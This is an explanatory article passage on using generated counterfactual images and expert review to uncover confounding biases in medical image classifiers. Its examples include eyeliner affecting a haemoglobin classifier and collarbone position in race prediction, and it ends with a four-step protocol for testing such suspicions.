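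Expert approval does not measure a classifier's accuracy. The dermatologists agreed most often with Scanoma about which image looked malignant, although other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma.

How often reviewers notice a feature is also a poor guide to how strongly it affects a classifier. DeGrave found that the two dermatologists usually agreed on whether a feature mattered and in which direction, but not on how often it appeared. The dermatologists noted a pinker background most often for the competition model, in 42% of pairs, but DeepDerm responded most strongly when the researchers tested colour directly.

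### Testing colour on real images

For that test, the researchers used a formula to shift the colour of all 20,260 of their dermoscopic images, then ran the classifiers again. Pinker images received lower melanoma scores from DeepDerm and higher ones from Scanoma, the same directions the dermatologists had found. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17, enough to move a lesion's score from 0.58 to 0.41, below a threshold of 0.5.

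This confirms that colour affects the classifiers, because the test did not use a generator. But colour is unusually easy to change without altering anything else. The researchers had no reliable way to add an irregular pigment pattern or remove hair, so they could not use this method to check most of the other features.

A similar test of brightness was inconclusive. In the earlier version of the study, DeGrave and colleagues presented the darker surrounding skin as a clue to why such classifiers perform worse on dark skin, though they could not separate skin tone from lighting. They later tested this by changing the brightness of real images, but the result depended on the method they used, so the thesis leaves the explanation open.

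### One attribute at a time

Progressive Exaggeration can change several features at once. Lang and colleagues used StylEx, which trains a generator with the classifier and then looks for internal settings that each change one visible attribute. With a smile detector, StylEx might show the jaw's effect separately from the mouth's.

During training, one loss keeps the redrawn image close to the original. Another penalises any difference between the classifier's output for the original *x* and for the redrawn image:

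*L*<sub>cls</sub> = *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*C*(*x*) ‖ *C*(*G*(*E*(*x*))))

*E* is the encoder, *G* the generator and *C* the classifier. This loss encourages the generator to preserve even faint details if they affect the classifier's output.

The generator has 5,952 settings. Lang and colleagues discarded the first 2,048, which tended to make coarse and unrealistic changes, and raised and lowered each of the others on 1,000 images. They kept a setting if it changed the classifier's score in a consistent direction and by more than 0.15 in enough of the images, usually about 10% of each class.

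The researchers applied the method to eight classifiers. Three used photographs of the front of the eye to detect cataracts, high blood sugar and low haemoglobin. Three used images of the retina to predict smoking, high blood pressure and sex. Two used chest X-rays to detect abnormalities and predict race. The researchers wanted classifiers with an accuracy score (AUC) of about 0.8 or more, where 0.5 is chance, but those for smoking and blood sugar reached only 0.71 and 0.70.

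The search produced 42 attributes, of which the panel examined 15 in detail. One expert in each field chose these 15 for being clear, distinct and physiologically plausible. The last criterion is risky in a search for bias because it can exclude artefacts, such as camera settings, that have no physiological basis. The experts still chose some artefacts, but they may have excluded others.

Eight people reviewed the eye attributes and seven reviewed the X-ray attributes. Each group included at least one specialist doctor, machine learning engineers, and researchers who study social influences on health. They saw five animated examples of each attribute and the resulting changes in the classifier's score. The doctors described the changes first, and the others read their notes before the group discussed possible explanations. This arrangement is good for generating ideas, but unlike the dermatologists'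 blinded review, it cannot show what each person would have noticed on their own.

| Classifier | Change that raised its score | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spoke-shaped clouding of the lens | Known sign |
| Smoking | Wider veins in the retina | Known association |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Larger left ventricle of the heart | Known sign |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Darker image | Possibly portable machines, often used for sicker patients |
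| Low haemoglobin | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Probably a stand-in for sex and age |
| High blood sugar | Paler edge of the eyelid | Possible new sign, related to gland disease |
| Black race | Lower collarbones | Probably the position in which the X-ray was taken |

The eyeliner result closely resembles the smile detector's bias. Women have lower haemoglobin on average and are more likely to wear eyeliner, so a classifier can use makeup to improve its predictions. The classifier also predicted sex, and adding eyeliner raised its "female" score too. This supports the panel's explanation, but both predictions came from the same network and training data. The researchers did not test the classifier on photographs of the same people with and without eyeliner.

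### What the patient records could confirm

The panel could check its explanation for the collarbones against the records. Collarbones usually appear higher in X-rays taken at a hospital bedside than in X-rays of standing patients. The panel had expected more bedside X-rays among Black patients, who have higher rates of hospital admission, but that would have linked Black race with higher collarbones, and the attribute linked it with lower ones. In this dataset, bedside X-rays made up 69% of Black patients' images and 76% of White patients'. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) report in a summary of the study, *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, that this difference matches the direction of the attribute.

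The match makes the explanation plausible, but X-ray position can account for only a small part of the classifier's success. According to the published counts, 31% of Black patients' images were standing views, compared with 25% of everyone else's. A classifier that used only this difference would have an AUC of about 0.53, far below the actual classifier's 0.96. The records also show only that position and race were linked in the data. To find out whether the classifier used that link, the researchers would have needed to test how it responded to position.

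In another reversal, a pale ring around the cornea, which becomes more common with age, lowered the blood-sugar classifier's score. Before they knew the direction of the effect, the medical experts on the panel had expected the ring to raise the score, because blood sugar tends to rise with age. Researchers who knew the dataset then suggested that the screening programme had referred its sickest patients elsewhere, leaving healthier older patients behind. Plots of blood sugar and eye disease by age supported this. The experts' first explanation had also sounded reasonable, so medical plausibility alone is weak evidence.

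### A black dot on chest X-rays

The medical reviews had no known answer to score the reviewers against. In *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023) created one by adding a black dot to the centre of some chest X-rays. They say they added it to 90% of the images showing pneumonia, but by their own counts it was 5,413 of 6,939, or 78%. About 10% of the healthy images also had the dot.

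They trained an ordinary classifier and one that used GroupDRO to reduce its reliance on the dot, then made counterfactuals for both. A separate detector *d* estimated the probability that an image contained the dot. Their score is the change in that probability between the original *x* and the counterfactual *x*<sub>cf</sub>:

SCLS = |*d*(*x*) − *d*(*x*<sub>cf</sub>)|

If the detector's estimate falls from 1.0 to 0.2, the score is 0.8. Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with real medical devices, such as pacemakers, which were much more common in their images of patients with fluid around the lungs than in those of healthy people.

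| Disease and misleading feature | Ordinary classifier | GroupDRO classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, black dot | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Fluid around the lungs, medical devices | 0.76 | 0.22 |

In the published examples, the ordinary classifier's counterfactuals removed the dot from a sick patient's X-ray and enlarged it in a healthy person's. The GroupDRO classifier's counterfactuals changed the lungs instead. Both sets of images stayed close to the originals and changed the classifier's answer by similar amounts, so standard measures hardly distinguished them.

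Most of the difference probably came from the classifiers. The dot also differed between real sick and healthy images, which could have led the generators to alter it, but this applied to both generators. The remaining 0.22 for devices is harder to interpret because the device detector was less reliable, with an AUC of 0.82 compared with 1.0 for the dot.

No doctors took part, and recognizing that a black dot is not a sign of pneumonia requires no medical training. Medical devices are a better test of expertise. DeGrave describes earlier classifiers for collapsed lungs that relied on chest drains. A doctor would know that drains are inserted after the diagnosis and so would not help to find untreated patients.

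### What experts cannot tell from the images

Experts can recognise a drain or an accepted sign of melanoma, but an unfamiliar feature may have several explanations. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, who co-wrote the skin study, suggests that a classifier's training data may have included many melanomas on hairy skin. Hair could also indicate where on the body the lesion was. Her suggestion would fit only the cases in which hair raised the melanoma score, and in dermoscopic images hair usually lowered the score. More counterfactuals would not settle the question. Counting the training images that show hair might, but this is impossible for the two apps unless their developers release the data.

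Experts also cannot report a feature that the generator fails to change. DeGrave suspects his generators were poor at changing lesion size. If so, the experts could have missed a bias like the follicle classifier's reliance on size.

*Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) found that eye specialists could hardly distinguish retinal counterfactuals generated by diffusion models from real images. This realism makes the counterfactuals easier to interpret medically, but experts may be less likely to notice when the generator has added a feature that the classifier does not use.

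Other recent work tests whether explanations help specialists make diagnoses. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with an AI system that gave explanations than with one that did not. This improvement is useful in a clinic, but it does not show whether the dermatologists could detect a bias in the system. The review *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* (2026) still lists heat maps among the common explanation methods and warns against treating any explanation as proof that a model is reliable.

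### Turning a suspicion into a finding

An auditor can test a suspicion such as the one about eyeliner in four steps:

1. Write down the expected effect before testing it, for example that eyeliner raises the low-haemoglobin score.
2. Photograph a new group of people with and without eyeliner on the same day, in random order and under the same lighting. Their haemoglobin will be practically the same in both photographs, so a consistent difference in score must come from the makeup.
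3. Check patient records to see whether eyeliner is still associated with low haemoglobin among people of the same sex and similar age.
4. Count how many diagnoses change, and repeat the test with patients from another clinic.

The second step has a precedent in dermatology. DeGrave describes a study in which researchers drew surgical ink markings on patients' skin, compared a cancer classifier's output before and after, and found that the classifier relied partly on the ink. An auditor could test a smile detector the same way by having people put on lipstick or a wig, but couldn't change the shape of their jaws.

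The second and third steps together help to separate the possible explanations:

| Does changing only the feature change the score? | Is it still linked to the disease among similar patients? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Confounding bias |
| Yes | Yes | A possible disease sign, or a confounding attribute missing from the records |
| No | Yes or no | The generator changed it unnecessarily, or the classifier uses something that changed with it |

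The fourth step measures the harm. Suppose the classifier wrongly reports low haemoglobin for 12 of 100 healthy women when they wear no eyeliner and for 20 of the same women when they do. Eyeliner would then cause eight more false alarms, on net, per 100 healthy women, which a clinic could weigh when deciding whether to use the classifier.
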